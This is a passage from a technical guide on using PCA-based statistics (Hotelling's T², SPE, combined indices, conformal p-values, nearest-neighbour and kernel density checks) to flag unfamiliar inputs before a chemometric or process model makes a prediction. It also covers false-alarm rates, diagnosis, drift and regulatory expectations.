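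The same case shows how easy it is to misapply the formula. Nomikos and MacGregor state that z must have the same sign as h₀, but this condition is easy to lose when copying the equation. Here h₀ is −0.31, so z must be negative. With z at +2.33 instead of −2.33, the limit is 0.43, well below the average SPE of 2, and the gate would flag practically every input.

With many variables, computing the discarded variances directly takes a lot of computation. Nomikos and MacGregor had 1,000 variables, so the covariance matrix of their residuals has a million entries. They worked instead with the 36-by-36 matrix V = EEᵀ/(N − 1), where E holds the residuals, one row per batch. V has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, so θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the sums of the diagonal entries of V, V² and V³.

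Another option is to estimate g and h from a sample of SPE values. If the sample has mean m and variance v, then g = v/(2m) and h = 2m²/v. Nomikos and MacGregor did this at each of the 100 time points in a batch because it was faster. They warn that outliers or a small sample can distort the result. With only 36 values per time point, they pooled each point's values with those from the two on either side of it to steady the limits.

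Software conventions can also change the limit. SAS's *Computing SPE Control Limits* describes a chart with upper and lower limits, each assigned half of the false-alarm rate. Setting the rate to 1 percent therefore puts the upper limit at the 99.5th percentile, about 2.1 in the example instead of 1.84. A gate needs only the upper limit, because an unusually small residual is no reason to withhold a prediction. JMP's *Statistical Details for Monitoring Statistics* (2026) describes DModX, a rescaled version of SPE that some programs report. A limit calculated for SPE can be applied to DModX only after the same rescaling.

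### Four inputs against the limits

The table compares four inputs with the limits of 7.33 for T² and 1.84 for SPE.

| Input | Values (x₁, x₂, x₃) | T² | SPE | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1) | 1.15 | 0 | Neither |
| B | (3, 3, 3) | 10.4 | 0 | T² |
| C | (1.5, −1.5, 0) | 0 | 4.5 | SPE |
| D | (5, 5, 0) | 12.8 | 16.7 | Both |

A is an ordinary input somewhat above average. B has the usual relation between the variables but lies far from the centre. D is far from the centre and also breaks the relation, because its third value is at the mean while the other two are five standard deviations above it.

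Like the earlier two-variable input (1.5, −1.5), C combines ordinary values in an unusual way. If the data are normally distributed, about one ordinary input in 77,000 has an SPE of 4.5 or more. In MacGregor and Kourti's commercial example, a product lot passes both single-variable charts but draws a customer's complaint.

### False alarms add up

A gate with two limits has more false alarms than either limit alone. For normally distributed data, T² and SPE are independent, so 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 percent, of ordinary inputs pass both 99 percent limits. The gate flags the remaining 1.99 percent.

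To keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 1 percent, the analyst can allow each limit 0.5 percent. This works even when the two distances are not independent, because the combined rate cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates. The T² limit then rises from 7.33 to 8.8 and the SPE limit from 1.84 to 2.1. Inputs B, C and D still exceed them.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most flags can be false if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 inputs come from a different population and the gate flags all of them. With two 99 percent limits, it also flags about 198 of the 9,950 ordinary inputs, so about four in five flags are false.

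Checking the same object repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Nomikos and MacGregor calculate that 100 independent checks during a batch, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 63 percent of good batches. Successive readings from a reactor are not independent, so they counted how often the reference batches crossed the limits. For SPE, 1.2 to 1.5 percent of readings exceeded the 99 percent limit. They call this the overall error rate, but it is a share of readings. The share of good batches with at least one alarm could be much higher, and would matter more to an operator who has to respond to each alarm.

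*Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components and Their Use* (2015) found that autocorrelation, the tendency of successive values to be related, can lower the false-alarm rate of PCA charts and delay the detection of a shift, especially when the autocorrelation is negative. The effect was small for larger shifts. Autocorrelation also makes N misleading. Fifty readings taken a minute apart may contain little more information than a handful of independent ones, but the F formula still uses N = 50.

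A limit on single inputs is also slow to reveal a small, lasting change. If the retained score in the example shifts by one standard deviation, only about 4 percent of the shifted inputs exceed the T² limit. MacGregor and Kourti describe charts that accumulate evidence over time, including one that plots a weighted average in which recent inputs count most. If each new input has a weight of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average score settles at only 0.23, so a lasting shift of 1 is easy to see. This chart can show that the inputs have drifted, but it's a poor basis for withholding a single prediction because the average also reflects earlier inputs.

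### Combining the two distances

Some analysts prefer a single number. Yue and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, combine SPE and T² for fault detection. The index divides each distance by its limit and adds the results:

φ = T²/(T² limit) + SPE/(SPE limit)

Box's approximation also works for φ, because φ is also a weighted sum of squared normal scores, and it gives a 99 percent limit of about 1.35 in the three-input process. A limit of 1 would be too low, because an input with both distances at 60 percent of their limits has a φ of 1.2, and ordinary inputs reach that value more than 1 percent of the time. B has a φ of 1.42, C has 2.4 and D has 10.8, so φ flags the same three inputs as the separate limits.

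The decisions differ for inputs near the limits. On a plot of T² against SPE, the separate limits enclose a rectangle, while the φ limit encloses a triangle. An input with a T² of 6 and an SPE of 1.5 passes both separate limits, but its φ of 1.63 exceeds the φ limit. An input with a T² of 8 and an SPE of 0.1 exceeds the T² limit, but its φ of 1.15 is within the φ limit.

Yamanaka and colleagues use half of φ, with a limit of 1. They found that two separate indices made the display harder for plant operators to understand. They also convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1, with the limit at 0.5, so that frequent sensor outliers do not produce very large values. Averaging makes the gate much more tolerant. In the three-input process, B gets 0.71 and passes even though its T² is 42 percent above the limit. About 8 in 10,000 ordinary inputs would exceed an average of 1, while 100 in 10,000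 would exceed each separate limit.

Alexey Pomerantsev and Oxana Rodionova, who work on statistical methods for chemistry, weight the distances differently. They divide each distance by its average in the reference data and multiply the result by the distance's effective degrees of freedom, which they estimate from the data. They add the two scaled distances and compare the sum with a chi-squared distribution that has their combined degrees of freedom. In the three-input process, T² has an average of 1 and one degree of freedom, while SPE has an average of 0.4 and two, so the sum is T² + 5 × SPE. Its 99 percent limit is 11.3. C and D are well above it, but B, at 10.4, passes. Pooling the distances makes the gate less sensitive to a departure that appears in only one of them.

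No way of combining T² and SPE is best for every kind of unfamiliar input. Separate limits show which distance was too large, but an analyst can still inspect T² and SPE individually after a combined index flags an input.

### Limits from fitted residuals are too tight

The F formula widens the T² limit to allow for a small reference set. Neither SPE formula adjusts for this, because both treat the discarded variances as known. In the three-input process, an average SPE estimated from 50 rows has a standard error of about 14 percent. A limit 14 percent too low flags 1.9 percent of ordinary inputs, and one 14 percent too high flags 0.5 percent.

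There is also a systematic error, because the reference rows used to fit the components have smaller residuals than new inputs. The components reproduce some of the random noise in the reference rows, and a new input has different noise.

The error is worst when the reference data have far more variables than rows. Suppose 20 rows contain only unrelated noise in thousands of variables. Each component then removes about one nineteenth of the reference rows' variation but almost none of a new input's. After three components, the average SPE of the reference rows is roughly 76 percent of the average for new inputs. With so many variables, SPE hardly varies from one input to the next, so a limit taken from the reference rows would flag nearly every new input. Real data have some structure and usually show a smaller gap.

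In *The effect of the size of the training set*, Ramaker, van Sprang and colleagues (2004) used simulated process data and found that the wrong number of components can seriously distort the false-alarm rate and that small training sets make the rate worrying. Leaving out one row at a time partly solved the problem. The analyst refits the component model without the row and calculates the row's T² and SPE as if it were new, repeats this for all N rows, and sets each limit from the N values of that statistic.

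Leaving out single rows may not be enough when other rows from the same production run remain in the fit, so it is safer to leave out the whole run.

The SPE limits that Nomikos and MacGregor set for monitoring have the same weakness, because they calculated them by passing the 36 reference batches through the finished model. They later counted how often readings from the same 36 batches crossed those limits, so the close agreement with the intended rate is weak evidence of how the limits would perform on new batches. One new batch that had run well also stayed within the limits, but a single batch cannot establish a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

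### Limits without a distributional assumption

All the formulas so far assume normal data. Scores are often approximately normal, because each is a weighted sum of many variables and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. If the scores have heavier tails, ordinary inputs exceed the limit more often than intended. For example, if a score follows a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1, about 2.1 percent of ordinary inputs exceed the 99 percent chi-squared limit.

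Light tails cause the opposite error, a limit that is too high, which is more dangerous for a gate. Suppose the retained score in the three-input process is spread evenly over a range, as it might be if engineers ran a planned series of settings. The largest possible T² in the reference population is then 3, but the normal formula sets the limit at 7.33. The gate therefore accepts scores up to 2.7 standard deviations from the centre, although the data stop at 1.7.

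For the reactor data, Nomikos and MacGregor set limits that 5 percent of first-component scores should have exceeded, but only 0.2 to 0.6 percent did. The reference batches formed two clusters with a slight gap between them along that component. This could explain the shortfall, because two clusters give a large standard deviation but few extreme values.

The alternative is to use held-out inputs. The analyst fits the component model to one part of the reference data, calculates the distance for each of n inputs in the other part, and compares new inputs with those n values. The comparison gives a conformal p-value:

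p = (1 + number of held-out values at least as large as the new one)/(n + 1)

The gate flags the input if p is at or below the chosen false-alarm rate. The method does not assume that the distances follow a particular distribution. If the new input comes from the same population as the held-out ones, its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it ranks in the top 1 percent is at most 1 percent.

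The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), when the new input's distance is larger than every held-out value. A gate with a 1 percent false-alarm rate therefore needs at least 99 held-out inputs. With 20, the smallest p-value is 4.8 percent, so the gate could not flag even the most extreme input. An analyst with only the 50 reference rows of the three-input process must use the normal formulas or accept a higher false-alarm rate.

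Ninety-nine held-out inputs are enough for the guarantee, but the limit is then the largest held-out value, which can vary a lot from one sample to another. The guarantee holds only on average over such samples, and about one sample in 20 gives a limit that flags 3 percent or more of ordinary inputs. With 999 held-out inputs, the limit is the tenth-largest value, and in 90 percent of samples the true false-alarm rate is between about 0.5 and 1.6 percent.

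Using separate p-values for T² and SPE brings back the problem of two limits. Holding the total false-alarm rate to 1 percent means allowing each 0.5 percent, which requires at least 199 held-out inputs. A single p-value avoids this. The analyst divides T² and SPE by their normal-theory limits and calculates the p-value from the larger ratio, which keeps the accepted region rectangular and requires only 99 held-out inputs. The normal-theory limits now only put the two distances on a common scale, so errors in them change the balance between T² and SPE but not the overall false-alarm rate. The limits must come from the fitting rows, because taking them from the held-out rows would undermine the comparison between new and held-out inputs.

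Conformal p-values still require the held-out and new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A random sample of last year's production does not meet this condition if the plant has since changed. Similarly, 99 readings from three production runs are not 99 independent examples of normal operation. If runs differ from one another, a gate meant for new runs needs many held-out runs, not just more readings from the same three.

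## Reading a flag and deciding what to do with the prediction

An input can exceed the T² limit, the SPE limit, both, or neither. The pattern gives a clue to the cause, but it also depends on the size of the deviation. Suppose one sensor in the three-input process reads too high while the other two are at their means. An error of 1.7 standard deviations pushes SPE over its limit of 1.84, but T² doesn't reach its limit of 7.33 until the error is about 7.6 standard deviations. Inputs from the same broken sensor therefore exceed only the SPE limit at first, and both limits if the error gets much larger.

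### What each pattern usually means

If an input is within both limits, the gate releases the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. For example, three bad batches in the DuPont reactor data had ordinary sensor records.

A high T² with an ordinary SPE usually means that familiar factors are present in extreme amounts, as in input B, (3, 3, 3), from the previous section. Fodor, Jókai and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Maturity of Plum Samples Using Fourier Transform Near-Infrared Technique*, found one such case among 68 plum samples. The component model described sample S16 well, but S16 lay far from the centre of the data.

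A high SPE with an ordinary T² suggests that a correlation no longer holds, a sensor is faulty, or the sample contains something new. A new constituent can add an absorption band that the retained components can't reproduce. Three of the plum samples had high residuals and ordinary T² values. Fodor and colleagues kept them in the model because they judged that the unexplained variation lay in less important parts of the spectrum.

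One of the three, S21, was also unusual in that its soluble solids, which are mostly sugar, were in the range for ripe fruit but its acidity was not. Acidity normally falls as sugar rises, and a sample that breaks this correlation can have a higher SPE. The study doesn't link the two findings, and one plum isn't enough to establish a connection.

When an input exceeds both limits, the material is often quite different from the reference data. For a pesto production line, Tanzilli and colleagues fitted four components to 294 spectra from normal operation and tested the limits on 165 others. Five groups of test spectra exceeded both limits, all from restarts, and no other test spectrum exceeded the T² limit. An earlier analysis had already identified the restarts, so the charts confirmed a known difference. The researchers suspect that the probe was measuring material left in the line from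 before the stop.

### Finding the variables responsible

Contributions divide each distance among the input variables. A variable's contribution to SPE is its squared residual. Its contribution to T² is

Σₐ tₐ pₐⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)/λₐ

where pₐⱼ is the weight of variable j in component a. These terms add up to T², although some of them can be negative. In the three-input process, the formula reduces to s × xⱼ/7.8, where s is the sum of the three inputs.

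| Input | Contributions to T² (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Contributions to SPE (x₁, x₂, x₃) |
|---|---|---|
| B: (3, 3, 3) | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| C: (1.5, −1.5, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 2.25, 2.25, 0 |
| D: (5, 5, 0) | 6.4, 6.4, 0 | 2.8, 2.8, 11.1 |
| Faulty x₁: (4, 0, 0) | 2.1, 0, 0 | 7.1, 1.8, 1.8 |

For C, the contributions point to x₁ and x₂, which have moved in opposite directions although they normally move together. The contributions don't show which of the two is wrong, or whether either sensor is faulty.

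The last row shows how a fault can smear onto healthy variables. Only x₁ is wrong, but a third of the SPE falls on x₂ and x₃. The component model reconstructs each variable as the average of all three, so an error of 4 in x₁ raises every reconstructed value by 1.33. The sensors for x₂ and x₃ correctly read zero, but each has a squared residual of 1.8, about 13 times its average in the reference data. An operator who looked only at x₂ would think it had a serious fault.

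Input D is harder to interpret. Two thirds of its SPE comes from x₃, which is exactly at its mean, while its T² comes entirely from x₁ and x₂. These contributions are consistent with either a real change in the process and a stuck x₃ sensor, or a correct x₃ reading and a fault shared by the other two sensors.

One way to narrow down which variables may be faulty is to replace each in turn with the value that best fits the others and see how far SPE falls. For the faulty input (4, 0, 0), replacing x₁ lowers SPE from 10.7 to zero, while replacing x₂ or x₃ lowers it only to 8.0. For C, replacing either x₁ or x₂ lowers SPE to 1.1, within the limit, and replacing x₃ leaves it unchanged. For D, replacing x₃ with 5 lowers SPE to zero but raises T² from 12.8 to 28.8. If x₃ is the only faulty sensor, the process is therefore even further from its usual state than it first appeared.

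This method works best when only one sensor is at fault. It's less useful for spectra, where a real change usually affects many neighbouring wavelengths, but a chemist can look for recognisable bands instead. Tanzilli and colleagues used the component loadings to trace the pesto restarts to wavelengths they associate with lignin and olive oil. The strongest band in the first component, near 1400 nm, did not contribute to the difference.

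### Two tests on unfamiliar spectra

*Application of partial least squares discriminant analysis to mid-infrared spectral data* (Collazos-Escobar, Bahamón-Monje and Gutiérrez-Guzmán, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies whether producers used wet, semi-dry or dry processing on coffee after harvest. The data set has 162 samples, half green (unroasted) and half roasted, with 1,798 absorbance values each. To demonstrate the gate, the researchers fitted the model to roasted coffee only, then gave it spectra from other materials.

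Green coffee, parchment coffee (dried coffee still in its inner husk), dried cocoa and roasted cocoa all exceeded the 99 percent limits for both T² and SPE. The roasted coffee samples stayed within the limits. The gate is useful here because a classifier that must choose among three coffee processes would assign cocoa to one of them.

But these materials are easy to tell apart. Roasting reduced the coffee's moisture from 10 or 11 percent to about 2 percent, and the green and roasted spectra differ visibly. Collazos-Escobar and colleagues say they chose the cocoa and parchment coffee because their spectra were different, and that the example is not an external validation of the classifier. All their coffee was one variety from one part of Colombia. Roasted coffee of another variety or from another region would be a harder and more realistic test. They also don't say whether the roasted samples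 within the limits were new to the model, so their results don't give a false-alarm rate for new roasted coffee.

The second test used a fault that might occur in normal operation. In *Partial Least Squares, Experimental Design, and Near-Infrared Spectrophotometry for the Remote Quantification* (2023), Sadergaski, Irvine and Andrews at Oak Ridge National Laboratory predicted nitric acid concentration from near-infrared spectra. They pumped acid through a measuring cell and recorded a spectrum every two seconds while diluting the acid from 8 to about 0.4 moles per litre (M). Three times, they lifted the tube out of the liquid for about 15 seconds to let in air.

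In one study, spectra affected by bubbles exceeded a T² limit set at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. They resembled normal spectra but were much less intense. A physical disturbance can therefore produce a high T², even though people often associate measurement faults with SPE. The study doesn't report an SPE limit, so we can't tell whether these spectra would have exceeded that too.

The predictions for the flagged spectra fell outside the expected course of the dilution, which is good evidence that the flags were useful. Sadergaski and colleagues also report an average uncertainty of 0.63 M for five outlying predictions, compared with 0.09 M for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence because the software calculates uncertainty partly from leverage, so the uncertainty rises with T² whether or not the prediction is wrong.

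### What to do with a flagged prediction

Re-measuring is often the easiest response, and it works well when the flag was caused by a bubble, a badly positioned sample or a brief electrical fault. If the second reading is within the limit, the system can use the prediction from that reading. If it exceeds the limit again, a momentary fault is less likely. The number of repeats should be fixed in advance, because an analyst who keeps measuring until a reading passes may be selecting the one that hides the problem.

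A reference method, usually a slower laboratory test, replaces the withheld prediction with a measured value. If the system stored the prediction, the operator can compare the two to see whether the prediction would have been right. Without these records, the operator can't tell how many flags prevented an error.

Withholding a prediction is harder when an automatic controller needs a number immediately. The controller can keep using the last accepted value, but the resulting error depends on how fast the process is changing. Based on the volumes and pump rates in the nitric-acid study, the concentration would have fallen by about 1.4 M in the first 15 seconds of dilution. Near the end, it would have changed by only about 0.01 M in the same time, which is less than the model's typical error of 0.08 M. Holding the last value through a 15-second bubble would therefore cause a large error early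 in the dilution but a negligible one near the end.

Another option is to release the prediction with a mark. This is suitable when a person reads the result and can treat it with caution. The mark has no effect if the receiving software ignores it, and it's easily lost when someone copies the number into another record.

Referring a flagged prediction to a person helps only if that person has information the gate didn't use. A process engineer can compare the variable contributions with the maintenance log, look at the sample or check a suspect sensor. Someone who sees only the flag and the predicted value has little basis for overriding the gate.

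Whatever the immediate response, the laboratory can keep the sample for retraining, provided that it also gets a reference measurement.

Whether to use a flagged prediction or an alternative depends on the probability p that the prediction is badly wrong, the loss L from using a badly wrong prediction, and the loss r from using the alternative. If the alternative reliably prevents the error, it's worth using when p × L is greater than r.

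In the previous section's example, a gate flagged 248 of 10,000 inputs, of which 198 were false alarms and 50 were unfamiliar. Suppose the predictions are badly wrong for 25 of the unfamiliar inputs and acceptable for the rest. If a laboratory test costs €200, testing all 248 costs €49,600 and catches 25 errors, or about €2,000 per error. That is worth paying to avoid releasing a defective medicine, but probably not to avoid slightly misjudging a batch of coffee.

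An unflagged wrong prediction incurs the full cost L, and nothing prompts anyone to look for it. Lowering the limits catches some of these cases but also causes more false alarms. To estimate how many remain, the operator also has to send a random share of unflagged inputs for reference measurement.

### When there are too many flags

If four out of five investigations find nothing wrong, operators have good reason to expect the next one to find nothing. They may start to dismiss flags without looking, or switch the gate off. A missed fault is then more likely than the gate's detection rate suggests, because that rate counts flagged faults as detected whether or not anyone responds.

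Fast measurements can produce more false flags than anyone could investigate. At one spectrum every two seconds, a 5 percent limit would produce an average of 1.5 false flags a minute during normal operation.

Requiring three flags in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every four or five hours if the readings were independent. Successive readings usually aren't, so the real reduction would be smaller. The rule can also miss short faults. If the bubble flags were as sparse as the five outlying predictions that Sadergaski and colleagues mark, at least two of the three air leaks might not have produced three flags in a row.

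It's better to decide separately whether to discard a prediction and whether to call someone. The software can discard each flagged reading, since another arrives two seconds later, and alert an operator only when flags become frequent. In a laboratory that measures one sample an hour, a single flag may justify a call.

The operator should also record what each investigation found. If most flags from one sensor turn out to be harmless, repairing the sensor or adding properly tested examples to the reference data may solve the problem. Raising the limit for every input would also reduce the alarms, but it would hide unrelated faults.

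### What regulators ask for

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the use of near infrared spectroscopy by the pharmaceutical industry* (2014) says that each spectrum should pass a "statistical spectral quality test" before the model makes a prediction. The test compares the spectrum with the range used to calibrate and validate the model. The guideline gives Hotelling's T² and distance to model, a measure based on the same residual as SPE, as examples. It calls running the model on a sample that fails the test "poor scientific practice", so reporting the prediction with a flag would be hard to justify under the guideline.

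A company must describe the test and the samples used to set it up, and explain why the test is suitable. The whole procedure should also reject samples outside its scope, such as placebos and products with the wrong active substance or the wrong proportions of other ingredients. These samples are harder to reject than cocoa is for a coffee model, because a placebo can closely resemble the real tablet.

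The European Medicines Agency distinguishes an unusual spectrum from a defective product. A flagged sample may still meet its specification. If the sample itself is unusual, the laboratory should test it with the reference method. After confirming that the sample is authentic, the laboratory may add the spectrum to the library and revalidate the model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is less specific about the statistics. Its *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) says that a method should be able to reject outliers, such as samples with high leverage or high residuals. It doesn't name T² or SPE, though both would fit. The guidance is not binding, so companies may use another approach that satisfies the law.

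The FDA also advises companies to evaluate the effect of bubbles in liquid samples and to consider a contingency procedure in case the instrument fails during production. The same procedure could cover a gate that withholds many predictions in a row, since this creates a similar problem.

Companies that use infrared analysers should also check the current editions of ASTM standards E1655 and D6122. In the EU, medicine manufacturers should check the status and final wording of Annex 22, the rules on AI in manufacturing that were in draft in 2025.

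### Slow drift and updating the reference data

Lamps age, measuring windows get dirty and suppliers change their materials. These changes can raise T² or SPE gradually, long before many individual inputs exceed a limit. The FDA says that US manufacturing rules require companies to have procedures for monitoring a model's predictions and diagnostics for trends and shifts, and it recommends continual monitoring.

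Whether an upward trend calls for updating the reference data depends on its cause. If the lamp is failing, the company should replace it. If a new supplier's material is acceptable and will remain in use, the company should measure its outcomes, test the predictor on it and then add it to the reference data. The European Medicines Agency recommends updating models as new batches become available, but also expects revalidation and regular critical review.

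Automatically updating the reference data can hide a sensor fault. Suppose the first sensor in the three-input process drifts upwards by 0.1 standard deviations a week. With fixed reference data, the drift alone pushes SPE over its limit in week 17. If the software instead recalculates the means every four weeks from the latest four weeks of readings, the drift never moves the sensor more than about 0.6 standard deviations from its current reference mean, which adds at most about 0.24 to SPE.

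After a year, the sensor is off by 5.2 standard deviations. The fixed check would give an SPE of about 18, ten times its limit, but the updated check still raises no flag. If nobody has refitted the predictor, it still uses the false readings as if they were correct. Refitting it might compensate for a constant error, but the compensation would cause a new error once someone repaired the sensor.

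Keeping a fixed copy of the original check alongside the updated one makes this visible. The distance between their means shows how far the reference data have shifted, even when each update is small. An engineer can then ask whether the process or the sensor has changed. Requiring independent reference measurements before each update also helps, because they can show that the predictions are getting worse even when the gate flags nothing.

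Updating only with accepted inputs makes the limits too tight, because each update leaves out the ordinary inputs that the gate flagged by chance and so shrinks the estimated variances. For a single normally distributed score and a large reference set, a gate with a 5 percent limit flags 8.8 percent of ordinary inputs after one such update and 14 percent after four, eventually settling at about 18 percent. With a 1 percent limit, the rate rises only to about 1.5 percent. To avoid the shrinkage, the analyst should put flagged inputs back into the reference data when an investigation finds that they were ordinary.

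Regulators require less for small updates than for changes of scope. The FDA doesn't expect a report when a company adds a few spectra to broaden the calibration set, if the main calibration parameters and the scope of validation stay the same. The site's quality unit must still approve the change. A new model built from a new calibration set for testing raw materials or intermediates does require a report. In Europe, extending a procedure beyond its approved scope requires a formal application to vary the product's authorisation.

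Many small additions could still move the accepted region far. The European Medicines Agency asks companies to specify and limit a model's statistical acceptance criteria to prevent "a drift into unsuitability" over its lifetime. For a gate, that means comparing each revision with both the original validated version and the previous one.

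## When one ellipse does not describe the training data

T² measures distance from a single centre, using one ellipse for the whole reference set. This works badly when the data form several groups or follow a curve. In *Principal Component based k-Nearest-Neighbor Rule for Semiconductor Process Fault Detection*, He and Wang describe both problems in chip making, where a mix of products splits the data into groups and most batch processes are nonlinear.

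### An empty centre with a T² of zero

Suppose a plant makes two grades of a product in equal amounts and records two variables. Readings for one grade centre on (−3, −3) and those for the other on (3, 3). Within each grade, the variables are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Across both grades, their correlation is 0.9, which comes entirely from the difference between the grades' means.

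The first component runs from one cluster to the other and has a variance of 19. The second has a variance of 1. If the analyst keeps only the first,

T² = (x₁ + x₂)²/38

SPE = (x₁ − x₂)²/2

With a large reference set, the 99 percent normal limit is 6.63 for both. The last column of the table gives the squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearer cluster, using that cluster's own mean and covariance.

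| Input | T² | SPE | D² from the nearer cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the centre of a cluster | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0), the empty middle | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| (7, 7), beyond a cluster | 5.2 | 0 | 32 |
| (0, 6), off the line between the clusters | 0.95 | 18 | 18 |

The empty middle gets the lowest possible T² and SPE, although only about one row in 8,000 lies that far from the centre of its own cluster. Readings would cross this region whenever the plant switched grades, and a predictor validated on steady production has not been tested there. The input (7, 7) also passes, because the gap between the clusters inflates the variance of the first component.

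Setting the limits from held-out rows gives the right false-alarm rate but can't fix this, because no limit excludes an input whose T² and SPE are both zero. Keeping the second component doesn't help either. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data, can also include areas with no data. Schultz and colleagues give the example of points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty interior.

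When training data lie on a curve, there may also be no data near their mean. If x₁ is spread evenly from −2 to 2 and x₂ = x₁², the mean is (0, 1.33). T² is zero at the mean, but the nearest point on the curve is about 1 unit away.

### Signs of clusters, curves and heavy tails

A plot of the first two scores often reveals the problem. Clusters appear as separate clouds, and a curved relationship appears as an arc. Some clusters separate only along a later component, so several pairs of scores are worth plotting.

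Curvature also shows in a plot of SPE against a score. A straight component crosses the curve, so SPE is small near the crossings and larger between them and at the ends.

The analyst can check this numerically by standardising each score and averaging its fourth power. A normal distribution gives 3, while the first score in the two-grade example gives 1.2. Heavy tails give more than 3. For example, a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom gives 9.

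The share of held-out rows above a normal-theory limit gives a similar clue. A share far below the expected rate suggests clusters, as in the DuPont reactor data, and one that is too high suggests heavy tails, although drift or overfitted components can also raise it. If heavy tails are the only problem, setting limits from held-out rows is usually enough, but clusters and curves need a different measure of distance.

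### A separate model for each cluster

The alternative closest to the standard check is a separate component model for each cluster. Each model has its own mean, loadings, variances and limits, and the gate passes an input if it is within both limits of at least one model. In the two-grade example, (0, 0) and (7, 7) now fail. Contributions can still be calculated because each model is an ordinary PCA.

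The analyst must choose the number of clusters and assign the rows to them, either from known labels such as product grade or with a clustering algorithm. Using too few clusters leaves gaps in the training data inside the accepted region, while using too many leaves each model with too few rows.

With 50 rows per grade and both components kept, the 99 percent T² limit for a new input is 10.6, and an input in the empty middle almost always exceeds it. With 10 rows per grade, the limit rises to 21.4, and the estimated covariances vary so much that an input in the middle would pass the check for at least one of the two models in about 70 percent of training samples of this size.

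If the clusters have similar shapes, the analyst can subtract each cluster's own mean and estimate one shared covariance matrix from all the rows. With 10 rows per grade, this lowers the limit to 14.2.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Some data have no clear clusters, or clusters that no ellipse fits. The k-nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape. It is the average distance from an input to the k closest reference rows:

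dₖ(x) = (|x − x₍₁₎| + … + |x − x₍ₖ₎|)/k

With 100 rows per grade and k = 5, this distance is about 0.2 at the centre of a cluster and about 2 in the empty middle.

The analyst usually standardises the variables, then chooses the type of distance, k and the limit. *Towards a generalized toxicity prediction model for oxide nanomaterials using integrated data* sets the limit at the average neighbour distance in the training set plus half a standard deviation. This limit is strict, because about 31 percent of normally distributed distances would exceed it.

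A single limit is also awkward when some regions contain many more rows than others. *Novelty Detection in MultiClass Scenarios with Incomplete Set of Class Labels* (2016) describes a score that compares an input's neighbour distance with the distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, give every training row its own limit:

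1. For each row, calculate the average distance to its k nearest neighbours.
2. From these averages, calculate a reference value, Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles.
3. Set each row's limit to its average distance from all the rows that lie within the reference value. A row with no others that close gets the smallest limit in the set.
4. Accept a new input if it lies within the limit of at least one training row.

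Isolated rows therefore extend the domain only to inputs almost identical to them. Sahigara and colleagues found that k made little difference unless it was very small, and suggested setting it to the cube root of the number of rows.

Sahigara and colleagues compared 13 checks on a model that predicts how strongly chemicals accumulate in organisms. The model used five descriptors and was trained on 378 chemicals, with another 95 for testing. The number of test chemicals flagged ranged from none to 29, depending on the check. Their own method flagged four, including chemical 33, whose prediction was off by more than two standard errors. The Mahalanobis check flagged six, but not chemical 33. It also flagged no chemicals in common with a range check on principal components, although Sahigara and colleagues say that the methods largely agreed on a common set of outliers.

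Nearest-neighbour checks also work with molecules described by lists of fragments. *QSAR Models for Predicting Oral Bioavailability and Volume of Distribution* averages an input's similarity to the three most similar training molecules. *A new high-accuracy QSAR model based on ultra-curated data* combines neighbour distance with a requirement that every small fragment of a new molecule occur in the training set. This requirement could catch the halogenated esters that pass a check on size and solubility, provided the training set contained no similar group.

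The main drawback of the neighbour rule is that the software has to keep every reference row and compare each new input with them. To address this, He and Wang combine the rule with principal components. But a search on the scores alone ignores the residual. The input (0, 6) has the same score as a cluster centre, so it would pass such a search, and only its SPE of 18 would flag it as unfamiliar.

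### Kernel density estimation

A neighbour distance with a small k can accept an input just because it lies near one stray row. Kernel density estimation uses all the nearby rows. It places a small hump, the kernel K, on each of the N reference rows and adds the humps together:

f(x) = Σ K((x − xᵢ)/b)/(N bᵐ)

Here m is the number of variables and b is the bandwidth, the width of each hump. The gate flags inputs where the density f(x) is low. Schultz and colleagues convert density into a dissimilarity score, 1 − f(x)/f_max, where f_max is the highest density at any training row. The score is 0 at the densest row and 1 where the density is zero.

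The bandwidth matters most. In the two-grade example, with many rows and Gaussian (bell-shaped) humps, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives the empty middle a dissimilarity above 0.998. A bandwidth of 3 gives it only 0.21, because the humps fill the gap. Too narrow a bandwidth leaves holes between ordinary rows. On the accumulation data, Sahigara and colleagues flagged 10 test chemicals with a Gaussian bandwidth of 0.462 and 29 with one of 0.237.

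Density estimation also gets harder as variables are added. If rows are spread evenly through a box, a smaller box that holds 1 percent of them needs sides 10 percent as long in two dimensions, 63 percent as long in ten and 83 percent as long in 25. A neighbourhood that large gives a poor estimate of local density. Real data usually occupy far less of the space, so the problem is often milder than in this example.

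### Kernel density on five data sets

Schultz and colleagues tested kernel density on four materials data sets and one synthetic set. They standardised the inputs and used the Epanechnikov kernel, which is exactly zero beyond one bandwidth from its centre, so any input farther than that from every training row has a dissimilarity of 1. The software estimated the bandwidth from distances between neighbours.

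They fitted four types of predictor to each set: random forests, and bagged versions of linear regression, support vector regression and neural networks. A bagged model averages the predictions of many copies, each trained on a random resample of the data.

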